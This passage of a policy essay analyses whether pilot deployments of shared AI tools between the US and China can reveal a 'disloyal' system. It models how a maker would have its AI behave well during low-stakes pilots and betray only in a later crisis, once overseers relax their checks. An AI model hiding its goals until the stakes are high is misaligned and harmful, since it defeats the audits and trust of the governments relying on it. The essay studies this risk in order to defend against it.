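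A faultless pilot raises a state's confidence in the same way as a clean inspection, and the size of the increase depends on d, the chance that a disloyal system would have revealed its disloyalty during the pilot. If d is 5%, the state in the treaty verifier example would go from 80% confidence to only about 81%. To reach the 90% it needs, it would require a d of about 56%, and ten more years of accurate weather forecasts would do little to raise d.

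The maker's incentives lower d further. Suppose a betrayal during the pilot would gain the maker 1, while a betrayal in a later crisis would gain it 100. Suppose also that an early betrayal has a 50% chance of exposure, which would end the project. If the maker thinks the AI has a chance r of ever being used in a crisis, an early betrayal loses it 0.5 × r × 100, or 50r, on average. It will wait whenever r is above 2%. Announcing a pilot as the first step towards a shared mediator raises r, which makes the pilot a worse test of loyalty.

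Starting small can still expose some cheats while little is at risk, because an impatient cheat takes small gains when they are offered. Partners can then raise the stakes with the rest. This works against a trader who needs money this month, but intelligence services have shown much more patience, as the CIA did with Crypto AG. Even so, a pilot could catch a crude loyalty that affects the system's behavior all the time, and it would catch many accidental biases, because those also appear in routine use.

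Competence shown in low-stakes use is more likely than loyalty to carry over to other uses, but only when the tasks are similar. A system that finds trawlers in radar images will probably be good at finding other ships, but that record would give little reason to trust its interpretation of a Chinese leader's speech. Even an honest system may fail in a crisis unlike anything in its training.

### What practice can change without proving loyalty

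The best reply to this objection is that pilots are useful for what people learn from them, even though they prove almost nothing about loyalty. American and Soviet naval officers met every year after 1972 to discuss specific incidents at sea, although neither navy trusted the other's intentions. Officials who had run a shared weather model would know how to approve an update, record a fault and settle a dispute about a score. Their inspectors would also have experience with a real system, and their staff would have practised working without it.

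Such skills can change a state's decision even if its confidence in the maker stays the same. Suppose inexperienced inspectors would catch 30% of hidden loyalties. After a clean audit, the state that started at 80% would be 85% confident in the treaty verifier, below the 90% it needs. Now suppose that after several years of pilots its inspectors can catch 60%, and practised fallback procedures have cut the loss from a disloyal verifier from 90 to 60, with the gain still at 10. A clean audit would then raise the state's confidence to 91%, above the new threshold of 60/70, or about 86%. The state could use the verifier even though it had learned nothing about loyalty from the pilots themselves.

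After years of successful pilots, officials may also stop checking a system's work, which is what a disloyal maker would be waiting for. To guard against this, the two governments could write down before the first pilot what they would require for each larger role in addition to a long clean record, such as a new audit and a tested fallback.

Political disputes may disrupt this cooperation before any of these issues matter. The US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent praised the military pledge but, in the same interview, called for a continued American lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Joint weather forecasting might survive such disputes better than the incident channel because it would not require either government to admit a failure in its own AI.
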